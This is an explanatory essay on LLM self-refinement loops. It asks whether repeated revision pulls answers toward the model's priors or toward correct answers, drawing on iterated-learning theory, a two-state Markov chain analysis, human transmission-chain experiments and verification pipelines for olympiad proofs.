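# Do repeated self-refinement loops pull language model outputs toward priors rather than truth?

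## How self-refinement loops work and what drift toward a prior means

In a self-refinement loop, a language model answers a question, then criticises and rewrites its answer for one or more rounds. Developers use these loops for computer code, translation, mathematics and conversation. They are easy to set up because they need only one model and a few instructions, with no further training. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the procedure its standard form and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, with almost no gain in mathematics. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that accuracy on arithmetic and common-sense questions generally fell when models reviewed their own answers unaided.

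In iterated learning, each learner infers something from data that the previous learner produced, then produces data for the next, much like the game of telephone. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions such a chain comes to reflect the learners' prior, regardless of what data the first learner saw. The prior is the set of probabilities the learners gave to the possible hypotheses before seeing any data. A model that repeatedly rewrites its own text resembles such a chain, with the same learner in every position. If the resemblance holds, many rounds of refinement would move an answer toward what the model already tended to produce, and the answer would be true only to the extent that those tendencies were already right.

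### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, while at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so the same input gives much the same output each time.

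At any temperature well above zero, a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. A model's default answer distribution is the set of probabilities of its possible answers when it is asked once, with no earlier answer in its context. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can compute this distribution directly. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept only the scores for the option letters and applied softmax to them. For answers many tokens long, such as worked maths problems or programs, they sampled repeatedly and counted how often the model was right.

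### One round of the loop

One example in *Self-Refine* is a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N. The model first receives the task and writes code that adds the numbers one at a time, which is correct but slow. The same model then receives the task and its program, with an instruction to give feedback, and comments that the code is slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better. Finally, it receives the task, the program and the comment, and writes a new version that uses the formula. The model's weights don't change during this process, and only text passes from one step to the next.

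Madaan and colleagues ran this loop for up to four rounds, stopping early if the feedback contained a stop signal, and gave the model all the earlier drafts and feedback each time. Yang and colleagues used a simpler version with no separate critique, in which they asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls rewriting without an explicit critique "direct refinement".

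The wording of the revision instruction also affects the result. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) held fixed 11 models' first answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions and varied only the instruction to revise. All five wordings lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and those that pushed harder for a different answer changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

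Some loops add a last step that accepts or rejects the rewrite. In one of Zhang's set-ups, the model had to reply KEEP or CHANGE, and the new answer replaced the old one only on CHANGE. Such a rule can leave nearly every answer unchanged. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers out of 1,319 both before and after revision. The rule had kept the old answer in 1,301 cases, 432 of them by default, without an explicit verdict. Because hardly any revision took place, the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that revision is harmless or useless for this model.

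### Where the feedback comes from

Answering, criticising and rewriting are separate steps that different systems can do. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, compare the answering model to a patient, the critic to a doctor and the rewriting step to the treatment. The critic may return just a score, which is easier to use in software, or a written comment, which can describe the fault.

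Drift depends most on whether the critic has information that the answering model lacked. Huang and colleagues introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for refinement in which the model receives no outside information after the question. External feedback is information from outside the model about its answer, such as a test result, a retrieved document or a human comment.

Researchers can easily test external feedback without noticing, even when they describe the experiment as self-correction. In some early experiments, they stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the answer key. The model never saw the key, but this was still external feedback, because only wrong answers went through another round. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, using GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The first answers were 75.8% right. Accuracy rose to 89.7%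 when the key determined when to stop, and fell to 38.1% after one round of review without it.

In a model-to-model pipeline, one model's output becomes the next model's input, as when one drafts and another edits. Pan and colleagues count comments from another trained model as external feedback, which is literally correct because the first model did not produce them. But a second model's opinion doesn't depend on the truth the way a test result does. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave 500 arithmetic problems to two models, then had each solve them again with the other's worked solutions in view. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it received Mistral's solutions. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% with Llama's.

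By July 2026 the field had largely moved to outside checks. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that almost every new system based its critique on outside evidence, such as a program run or a retrieved document. Papers on purely intrinsic correction had become rare. Outside checks are not always available, though, since an essay, for example, has no test suite.

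### Two things called a prior

Writers on self-refinement use "prior" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from this.

In the first sense, a prior is what a learner believes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule says that the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a learner gives hypothesis A a prior of 0.9 and hypothesis B a prior of 0.1, and then sees data four times as likely under B. The relative weights become 0.9 and 0.4, so B now has a probability of 0.4/1.3, or about 31%. The learner still prefers A, and would do so until the data were more than nine times as likely under B. Griffiths and Kalish therefore recommend thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. Memory limits and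 experience from other domains also shape a prior, so it need not be innate or specific to the subject.

In the second sense, a prior is the model's default distribution of answers to a particular question. The model has already processed the question, which is itself evidence, so this distribution is no longer a belief held before the evidence.

A task in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. A model reads a film review and guesses the rating, from 1 to 10, that accompanied it. Before seeing a review, the model might favor 7 or 8 if most ratings in its training data were in that range. That is a prior in the first sense. After reading a scathing review, it might put nearly all its probability on 2, which is its default answer distribution for that review. A loop that drifted toward the prior in the first sense would move the answer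 from 2 toward 7 and lose the content of the review, while one that drifted toward the default answer distribution would arrive, after many calls, at what one call gives.

Neither prior has to be false. If most reviews do come with a 7 or an 8, the first prior is knowledge about films, and it is useful when a review is vague. Griffiths and Kalish point out that every learning method needs some such bias to get from limited data to a general conclusion. Similarly, if a model asked for 7 × 8 nearly always gives 56, drift toward its default distribution is drift toward the right answer. A prior may be close to the truth on one question and far from it on the next, and whether a pull toward it helps also depends on how good the draft already was.

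In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the same pull made some film ratings more accurate and others less accurate. When language models revised ratings by human annotators, whose first attempts were generally less accurate than the models' own, the ratings mostly improved. Revising ratings by other language models, which were already fairly good, almost always made them worse.

Their results also suggest that both senses of "prior" apply. On a four-choice maths task, revised answers from four of the five models were statistically indistinguishable from fresh ones, as one would expect if revision drew again from the default distribution. On the film ratings, all five models did significantly worse after revising their own answers than on a fresh attempt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rating) rose from 1.59 to 2.06. A return to the default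 distribution cannot explain that rise, because a fresh draw would on average be as good as the first answer. Tao and colleagues suggest a pull toward a narrower range of habitual ratings, which is closer to the first sense, but they do not rule out other mechanisms. Part of the effect came from the instruction, which asked the model to agree or disagree with a rating by "another annotator". With a neutral instruction, the loss was smaller but still present.

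A model's writing may differ when it edits and when it writes from scratch. In an experiment on literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, Chen and colleagues report that refinement moved the text toward the refining model's own distribution. Fluency, style and terminology improved, while faithfulness to the original improved less, and not as consistently. The text drifted and improved at the same time, so a reader who judged only the style would have noticed only the improvement.

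### Right and wrong as a Markov chain

Mathematicians often use a Markov chain to work out where a repeated process ends up. A Markov chain is a sequence of random states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The simplest chain for a self-refinement loop has two states, right and wrong. The correction rate, *c*, is the probability that one round turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the error-introduction rate, *e*, is the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions in Reitich's experiment, 32 of its 81 wrong answers became right and 114 of its 419 right answers became wrong, so *c* was about 0.40 and *e* about 0.27.

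If a share *p* of answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c.

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second the wrong ones that the round repairs. Setting this equal to *p* gives the level at which losses and gains balance:

long-run accuracy = c / (c + e).

This is the chain's stationary distribution, the probabilities that a repeated random process settles into and then keeps. With two states, one number describes it. Griffiths and Kalish derive the same formula for a chain of learners who choose between two languages, where *c* and *e* become the probabilities of switching in each direction.

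If each round corrects a wrong answer with probability *c* = 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability *e* = 0.1, accuracy approaches 0.3/0.4, or 75%, wherever it starts. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right at the start, the first round spoils 90 and corrects 30, which leaves 840 right. If only 200 are right, it spoils 20 and corrects 240, which leaves 420.

| Round | Right, from a start of 90% | Right, from a start of 20% |
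|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 76.2% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 74.7% |

Each round multiplies the distance from 75% by 1 − c − e, which is 0.6 here, so the 70-point gap between the two starting points shrinks to less than half a point in ten rounds. At 75%, the loop still makes 75 correct answers wrong and corrects 75 wrong ones each round.

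Accuracy rises only while it is below the long-run level, so the same loop improves a bad set of answers and worsens a good one. Zhang's data fit this pattern. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled 19% of its right ones. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, on the yes-or-no reading questions, also corrected 35% but spoiled only 5%. Yet the small model gained 25.5 points and the large one lost 1.1. The small model started at 17%, far below the long-run level of about 65% implied by its rates, while the large one started at 89%, slightly above its level of about 87%. Zhang measured only one revision, so these levels assume that the rates stay the same in later rounds.

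Yang and colleagues tested that assumption over five rounds, with eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy in the remaining rounds, and the measured accuracies were close to the predictions. They also planted right or wrong first answers so that Llama3-8B's starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. All the runs converged on the same value. They call this value an upper bound, which is slightly misleading because the runs that started above it fell to it.

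The two-state model has limits. If both rates are zero, as in the OLMo run with its KEEP rule, the starting answer never changes. If the language model sees the full history of drafts, as in *Self-Refine*, the next answer depends on more than the latest one, and the two-state model may leave out something important. Reitich checked this on a short pipeline of three models by predicting the result of two steps from separate measurements of each step. The predictions were close on average, though for one group of tasks a probability was off by 13 percentage points.

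Averaging over unlike questions is probably the bigger problem. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery from a failed program depended overwhelmingly on the task. Suppose the correction rate of 0.3 in the worked case is an average over two equal groups of questions, one with a rate of 0.6 and one whose wrong answers the model never corrects. With *e* at 0.1 for both groups, accuracy settles at 86% in the first and zero in the second. Overall accuracy is then 43%, compared with the 75% calculated from the average rate.

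### Three views of where a loop ends

The two-state formula predicts where a loop ends up for any pair of rates, but it doesn't explain what sets the rates. It also treats all wrong answers as the same, so it cannot show which ones a loop tends to produce. There are three main views of where loops end up. The first is that a loop returns to the model's prior, so its final answers reflect the model's tendencies and keep little of the draft. The second is that it approaches the correct answer, because a model that checks its work corrects more answers than it spoils. The third is that it ends at whichever answer the model's own critic rates highest, whether or not that answer is true.

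Starting the loop from different answers, including deliberately wrong ones, is a limited test of the three views because, in their simple forms, all three imply that the starting answer loses its influence. If the starting answer still has some influence after many rounds, the loop may have several attractors, which are regions of outputs that it moves toward from many starting points, or it may have stopped changing the answer.

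Comparing the loop's final answers with single fresh answers is more informative. If a loop only returns to the default answer distribution, each answer should appear about as often among the final answers as among fresh ones, including each mistake. If the second view is right, more of the final answers should be correct. If the third is right, the final answers should differ from fresh ones in whatever direction the critic rewards. A prior in the first sense is harder to test this way, because the model's leanings have to be measured before it has seen the question.

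Measuring accuracy requires an answer key that the loop never uses. If the loop starts from a poor draft, a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that refinement moves answers toward the truth, because a return to the model's default distribution would produce the same rise. A better test is to compare the accuracy of refined answers with that of answers the model writes from scratch.

The last observation is the model's own score for its output. On the second view, the score and the true accuracy should rise together. On the third view, the score should climb while accuracy stays flat, which would mean that self-bias is growing. Self-bias is the amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality. This pattern does not always rule out the first view, because a critic may give higher scores to text that is typical of its own model. Refining toward higher scores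 would then also move the output toward the prior.

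## The view that chains return to the learners' prior

In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments on what he called serial reproduction. One person studied a story or a picture and reproduced it from memory, the next person studied that reproduction and made another, and so on. Some details dropped out and new ones appeared. Bartlett concluded that each reproduction brought the material closer to the expectations of the people who passed it on.

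The evidence for this was rather loose, because it is hard to measure how much a story has changed or in which direction. Bartlett also had no independent record of what his participants expected beforehand, so almost any change could be read as a move toward their expectations. Few psychologists followed up his experiments over the next seventy years.

Linguists revived the method in the late 1990s, when Simon Kirby and others simulated simple learning programs passing a language from one generation to the next. The languages tended to become regular, with similar meanings expressed in similar ways. It was unclear whether this regularity came from the repeated transmission or from a preference implicit in the programs. Griffiths and Kalish therefore replaced the programs with learners that follow Bayes' rule, because such a learner's preferences are explicit in its prior.

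### Why the chain settles at the prior

In this model a hypothesis, *h*, is whatever the learner is trying to work out, such as which language the previous speaker uses. The data, *d*, are what the previous learner produced. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of every hypothesis given the data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

Here P(h) is the prior and P(d | h) is the probability that someone who holds *h* would produce *d*. The denominator, P(d), is the sum of P(d | h) P(h) over all hypotheses. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior. The learner samples one hypothesis, meaning it picks one at random in proportion to its posterior probability, and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

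Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner holds each hypothesis equals the prior. That learner produces any given *d* with probability P(d), the same quantity as the denominator above. The next learner then adopts a particular hypothesis *i* with probability

Σ P(i | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | i) P(i) = P(i) Σ P(d | i) = P(i),

where each sum runs over all possible data. The first step substitutes Bayes' rule, and P(d) cancels. The last step holds because the probabilities of everything that a holder of *i* might produce add up to 1. If one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, the next learner's does too, so the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain.

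This shows that a chain at the prior stays there. A chain that starts elsewhere converges to the prior if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Under those conditions, by a standard result about Markov chains, the chain has only one stationary distribution and approaches it from any start. Griffiths and Kalish also explain informally that this happens because the first learner's data enter the chain once, while the prior acts on it at every step.

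They also noticed that the process matches Gibbs sampling, a method statisticians already used. A Gibbs sampler draws pairs of values from a complicated joint distribution by repeatedly drawing the first value given the current second one, then the second given the new first one. A chain of learners does the same with hypotheses and data. Known results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply, including one that the distance from the final distribution shrinks geometrically, by roughly a constant factor per step.

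### A worked example with two hypotheses

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior of 0.8 and B 0.2. A learner who holds A sends the signal "a" and one who holds B sends "b", but one signal in ten is wrong. Each learner hears a single signal from the previous learner.

A learner who hears "a" gives A a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and B a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so A has a probability of about 97%. After "b", the weights are 0.08 and 0.18, and A still has a probability of about 31%.

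If the previous learner held B, the signal was "b" with probability 0.9 and "a" with probability 0.1. The new learner therefore adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973, or about 0.374. If the previous learner held A, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.094 that the new learner adopts B. These two probabilities can replace the correction and error-introduction rates in the formula for the long-run share of right answers. The long-run probability of A is then 0.374/(0.374 + 0.094), or 80%, which is the prior.

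How long this takes depends on the accuracy of the signal. The table gives the probability that a learner holds A when the chain began with someone who held B.

| Generation | Signal right 70% of the time | Signal right 90% of the time | Signal right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3% | 37.4% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 79.9% | 67.9% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 79.9% | 37.2% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 76.5% |

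All three chains are moving toward 80%. *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005), an earlier and shorter version of the proof, gives the general rule that a chain converges faster when the data are less informative. The exception is a perfect signal, which keeps a chain that starts at B there forever.

Out of 1,000 chains with the 90% signal, about 800 would hold A at any late generation, but none would settle there. Each would keep switching, staying at A for about eleven generations at a time on average and at B for fewer than three. The 80% is therefore also the share of time that a single chain spends at A over a long run.

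Griffiths and Kalish checked the result on a larger problem, with 260 possible languages for naming four meanings. Four of the languages were compositional, meaning that parts of a word stood for parts of its meaning, and the rest paired words with meanings arbitrarily. The compositional languages were common in the chain when the prior gave them half of the probability and rare when it gave them 1%. Over 10,000 generations, each language's share of the chain closely matched its prior probability, whether each learner saw one example or ten, but with ten examples a single language could last for hundreds of generations.

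Most experiments on self-refinement run for only a few rounds. A long draft may constrain the rewrite as tightly as a very accurate signal constrains a learner. If so, the answer would barely move in four or five rounds even if the theory were right, so a short experiment that found little movement would be weak evidence against it.

### Learners who choose the most probable hypothesis

Instead of sampling, a learner could always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, which gives it the best chance of matching the previous learner. This changes where the chain ends.

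In the example with the 90% signal, a learner who hears "a" adopts A, and one who hears "b" adopts B, which then has a posterior probability of 69%. Learners therefore copy the signal. The chain changes only when the signal is wrong, which happens with probability 0.1 in each direction, so it settles at 50% rather than the prior's 80%.

If the signal is right 70% of the time, the weights after "b" are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for A and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for B. The learner now adopts A after either signal, so the chain stays at A from the first learner on. The threshold between the two outcomes is a signal accuracy of 80%, equal to the prior for A.

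| Signal right | Long-run share of A if learners sample | Long-run share of A if learners maximise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 80% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 80% | 100% |

The end point does not reveal how strong the prior was in either case. With the 90% signal, any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 leads to 50%. Griffiths and Kalish also consider signals that fit both hypotheses equally well. If half of all signals are uninformative and the other half are right 90% of the time, a maximising learner adopts A after every uninformative signal. The probability of moving to A becomes 0.55 and that of moving away 0.05. The chain then settles at about 92% whether the prior for A was 0.89 or 0.51, so a slight preference can look like a strong one.

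Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, used this to explain Kirby's regular languages. Their model had four meanings, such as four verbs, and four classes of form, such as four ways of making a past tense. The prior leaned only slightly toward regularity. Each language that put all four verbs in the same class had a prior probability of 0.58%, against 0.34% for each that put every verb in a different class. With maximising learners who each saw ten examples, 5% of them wrong, these figures became 14.5% and 0.003%. The combined share of the four fully regular languages therefore rose from about 2% to 58%, and it reached 84% when each learner saw only three examples.

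In the journal version, *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded that if weak and strong biases produce much the same languages, natural selection has little effect on the strength of the bias, and the genes behind it can drift.

More data doesn't always weaken the exaggeration. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, simulated learners with three hypotheses and a prior of 70%, 20% and 10%. Sampling learners reproduced the prior almost exactly. Maximising learners who saw one observation ended with a third of the probability on each hypothesis, while those who saw two ended with 83%, 15% and 3%. Learners copied a single observation because it was enough to override the prior, but two observations could conflict, and learners then used the prior to choose between them.

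A language model can resemble either type of learner. At temperature 1 it behaves more like a sampler, and at temperature 0 more like a maximiser, although choosing the most likely token at each step need not produce the most probable answer. If a loop behaves like a chain of maximisers, an answer that the model only slightly prefers could displace the others over many rounds. The loop would then amplify the model's bias rather than simply return to its prior.

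It also limits what a researcher can infer from a loop's final answers. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that a feature found in nearly every language need not reflect a strong bias in language learners. Similarly, nearly uniform answers after many rounds need not mean that the model had a strong preference at the start.

With a prior of 80%, a chain can end at 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the signal and the decision rule. A theory that allows all of these outcomes can fit almost any result after the fact. The version with sampling learners makes a definite prediction, so it is the better one to test.

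### Chains of people learning a relationship

People may not behave like ideal Bayesian learners. In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) built on an experiment they had published two years earlier. In that experiment, 288 psychology students learned how the length of a horizontal bar related to the height of a vertical one. A student saw the first bar, guessed the height of the second, and then saw the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student answered 50 more without correction, half of them for lengths not seen in training. Those test answers served as the "correct" heights for the next student. The students did not know that their answers would train someone else.

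The students formed 32 chains of nine people. In eight chains, the first student learned a rising straight line, in which longer bars went with taller ones. Eight chains began with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs. Unlike Bartlett, the researchers had independent evidence for predicting where the chains should go, because earlier research had found that people learn rising lines most easily.

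By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line, most of them within a few generations. Three ended on a falling line and one had not settled. Falling lines also appeared for a time in other chains, including some that started from random pairs or the curve.

The minority results are consistent with the theory, which predicts a distribution of end points that includes some falling lines if people give them a modest prior probability. But two of the three chains that ended on a falling line had also begun on one, and nine generations may have been too few for the starting data to lose its influence. With 32 chains, the experiment could show the main direction of movement but not measure the final distribution closely enough to compare it with a prior.

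The researchers had identified the prior by what is easy to learn, but a chain in which people grew tired or careless might also drift toward the easiest pattern, without any Bayesian updating. To rule this out, they needed a task in which the prior could be measured another way and differed from one question to the next.

### Everyday quantities and accurate priors

Lewandowsky and colleagues used predictions about everyday life as such a task. For instance, they told participants that a man was 39 and asked how old he would be when he died. If the answer was 75, the next question of this kind gave an age drawn at random between 0 and 75. Each answer thus shaped the same person's next question, as happens when a model revises its own text.

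Thirty-five people each answered a chain of 20 linked questions about each of eight quantities, with the quantities mixed in random order. The first question in each chain used one of five starting values, which for life spans were 18, 39, 61, 83 and 96. Within one to four questions, answers from the different starting values no longer differed significantly. Real differences could have lasted longer without being detected, since only about seven people began from each value and the researchers set a strict threshold for significance.

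The researchers knew the real distributions of six of the quantities: life spans, the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, the takings and running times of films, the lengths of poems and the baking times of cakes. They pooled each person's last ten answers for each quantity and compared them with these distributions. The answers often resembled the real distributions. For example, answers about life spans clustered around a typical age, while those about film takings included many small values and a few very large ones. But the spread was wrong for pharaohs' reigns and film takings, and the shape seemed to differ for running times and baking times.

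The published goodness-of-fit figures (r²) compare people's answers with those a Bayesian learner with accurate priors would have given to the same questions, rather than with the raw frequencies. They ranged from 0.79 for running times to 0.99 for film takings and pharaohs' reigns, with a mean of 0.93. An r² of 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a straight line.

These numbers make the match look somewhat closer than it is. Each one compares two sets of values sorted from lowest to highest, which rise together even when their distributions differ. The predictions also used the ages and times shown to participants, which came from their own earlier answers. The typical error, which is easier to interpret, was about 7 years for life spans and 11 minutes for running times. So people's answers settled near the real frequencies for several quantities, but an average r² of 0.93 does not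 mean that their priors were 93% accurate.

Tiredness does not explain the results, because the same people, in the same session, converged on differently shaped distributions for different quantities. A general drift toward easy answers would not produce that. The results also counted against a simpler theory from the psychologists Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, in which a person recalls only two examples of, say, a life span and answers with the smaller one that fits. Someone who did that in a chain would soon repeat a single number, but people's answers kept changing with the age or time they were shown. Lewandowsky and colleagues caution that they could not separately observe people's prior and how people choose an answer. The data show only that the two together worked like sampling with a roughly accurate prior.

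Returning to an accurate prior is harmless for questions about a whole population, but it can lose information about an individual. A chain that ends with a realistic distribution of life spans has preserved good information about how long people live. In the chain that began with a man of 96, however, the first answer had to exceed 96 to make sense, and soon afterwards the answers were much the same as in chains that began with a man of 18. These later answers were sensible predictions for men in general but retained nothing that was known about this particular man.

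Convergence can therefore do harm even with an accurate prior when the question concerns a particular case. Less is lost if each learner also sees fresh evidence about the case, such as the original question.

### What the view predicts for self-refinement

Applying the theorem to a loop requires specifying the prior. If the question stays in the prompt every round, the prior is the model's default distribution over answers to that question. The possible answers serve as the hypotheses and the draft as the data.

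A return to that distribution would fix the ratio of the correction rate, *c*, to the error-introduction rate, *e*. If a model is right with probability *p* when asked once, the long-run accuracy *c*/(*c* + *e*) must equal *p*, so

c / e = p / (1 − p).

A model that is right 80% of the time on a question should correct wrong drafts at four times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the ratio should be 1.5. The rates themselves depend on how strongly the draft influences the rewrite.

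A model that revises its own first answers should therefore, on average, be as accurate as before. Huang and colleagues measured a large drop in accuracy after one round of unaided review, which does not fit this prediction unless the instruction to review changed the model's preferences.

The prediction depends on several assumptions, most of which Griffiths and Kalish state for their learners and each of which a real loop can break:

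- All the learners share one prior. A single model with fixed instructions comes close, but a new instruction can shift its preferences, and a pipeline may contain several models. In mixed chains, according to work reviewed in *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, the learners with the strongest biases tend to prevail.
- Each learner follows Bayes' rule, samples from the result, and knows how likely the previous learner was to produce the data under each hypothesis. A model that defers to any confident draft gives the draft too much weight. One that assumes every draft contains a mistake gives it too little.
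- Only the latest output passes to the next learner, and one learner produced it. In a large population the result still holds if everyone learns from one randomly chosen person. When Ferdinand and Zuidema let two sampling learners supply the data together, the chain no longer settled at the prior, because the mixture matched none of the hypotheses that the next learners considered. A loop that shows the model all its earlier drafts may break the assumption in a similar way.
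- Every answer can eventually lead to every other. A rule that keeps nearly all drafts, like the one Zhang tested, can prevent this.
- Nothing in the chain favours true answers over false ones.

The last assumption matters most for whether loops approach the truth. Griffiths and Kalish treat all hypotheses as equally likely to be passed on, and they acknowledge that selection could break the link between their chains and the prior. Suppose that B is true in the worked example and a checker blocks half of all changes from B to A. The probability of moving to A falls from 0.374 to 0.187, while the probability of moving to B stays at 0.094. The chain now settles at 67% for A instead of 80%, although every learner still has the same prior. If the checker blocked nine in ten of those changes, A would fall to 29%, and B, the true answer, would be more common.

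## The view that repeated checking leads to correct answers

A checker that blocks changes away from the truth can make a chain of learners end closer to the truth, even if every learner keeps the same prior. In a self-refinement loop without external feedback, the model has to do this checking itself. Those who expect loops to approach the correct answer argue that the model can do so, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

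### Why a second look can help

The number 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding them by hand takes many attempts, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find in any reasonable time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve an answer without new information because it may hold knowledge that it can't easily reach without more computation. They are replying to an objection they raise themselves, that by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no amount of reprocessing can create information the model lacks. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of chess has all the information needed to solve a chess problem, but may still need an hour to solve it.

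Computing the probability that a model assigns to a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model and question. For example, suppose an answer begins with token X with probability 0.6 and token Y with probability 0.4. After X, ten continuations are equally likely, so each full answer that begins with X has a probability of 0.06. After Y, only one continuation is possible, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. Software that always takes the most likely next token starts with X and misses the most probable answer.

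Huang, Block and colleagues tested whether this kind of checking is useful. They drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the answer the model gave the highest probability. This was often more accurate than taking the most likely token at each step. The method works only if right answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones, as they were for the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on competition maths problems. Where the model's most probable answer is wrong, the method would select that answer more reliably.

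### From Self-Refine to Olympiad proofs

*Self-Refine* introduced the current form of the loop, but its results only partly supported this view. The large gains came on tasks that judges scored by preference, such as conversational replies, and each round added less than the one before. There was almost no gain in maths, which Madaan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of spotting mistakes. Maths scores rose only when the model learned from the answer key that its answer was wrong. Preference scores measure how much a judge likes a text, so the negative result in maths is the better test of whether refinement approaches the truth.

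Later models did not do much better with the same method. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied one round of the method to five tasks with definite answers, including word sorting and competition maths. Average accuracy rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, but fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1.

A different second step worked far better for one of their models. The model wrote out the variables, the constraints and the type of problem instead of criticising its answer, then solved the problem again with this text and its old answer in view. On the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 39% to 88%. About 51% of the puzzles went from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong. The model received only the instruction from outside, so it already had what it needed to solve those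 puzzles but had not used it at first. The average gain over the five tasks was 24 points for GPT-4o-mini but only 5 for o3-mini and 3 for DeepSeek-R1. The last two models reason at length before they answer, so their first attempts may already include much of this work.

The most striking results supporting this view came from mathematical proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a loop for the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model writes a solution and tries once to improve it. The same model is then instructed to check the solution step by step and list its faults without fixing them, separating critical errors, which break the proof, from gaps in the justification. An optional step removes false alarms from the list. The model then revises the solution, and the check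 starts again. The loop accepts a solution only after it passes five checks, and stops without accepting one if serious faults persist.

The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without web search, code or other tools. The models scored lower without the loop when MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions, had each one write 32 solutions to every problem and choose its best. Human graders marked the chosen solutions, and Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena also ran the loop on a university competition, where Gemini scored 94.5% with it and 57.7% without it.

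These gains may not all come from checking. Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure when necessary, and their instructions put unusual stress on rigour. Their loop also let the model reason for longer. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. The second call gave it another 32,768, and the solutions improved noticeably before the model had checked anything. The results are therefore good evidence that more computation finds answers that a first attempt misses, but weaker evidence that the checks were responsible.

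Huang and Yang did not measure how often the checks were right, but they report from experience that the model seldom missed a critical error. If each check had an independent one-in-five chance of missing such an error, a flawed proof would pass five checks about three times in 10,000. But five checks by the same model may well miss the same errors, in which case repetition adds much less.

Other groups have since extended the design. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) credits Aletheia, an agent with separate parts for generating, verifying and revising solutions, with advancing the state of the art from Olympiad problems to research mathematics. Some of the newer systems use specially trained verifiers or formal proof checkers, which can provide more information than a model gets from rechecking its own work unaided.

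### How accuracy changes from round to round

Yang and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a loop after *t* rounds:

Acc_t = Upp − α^t (Upp − Acc₀).
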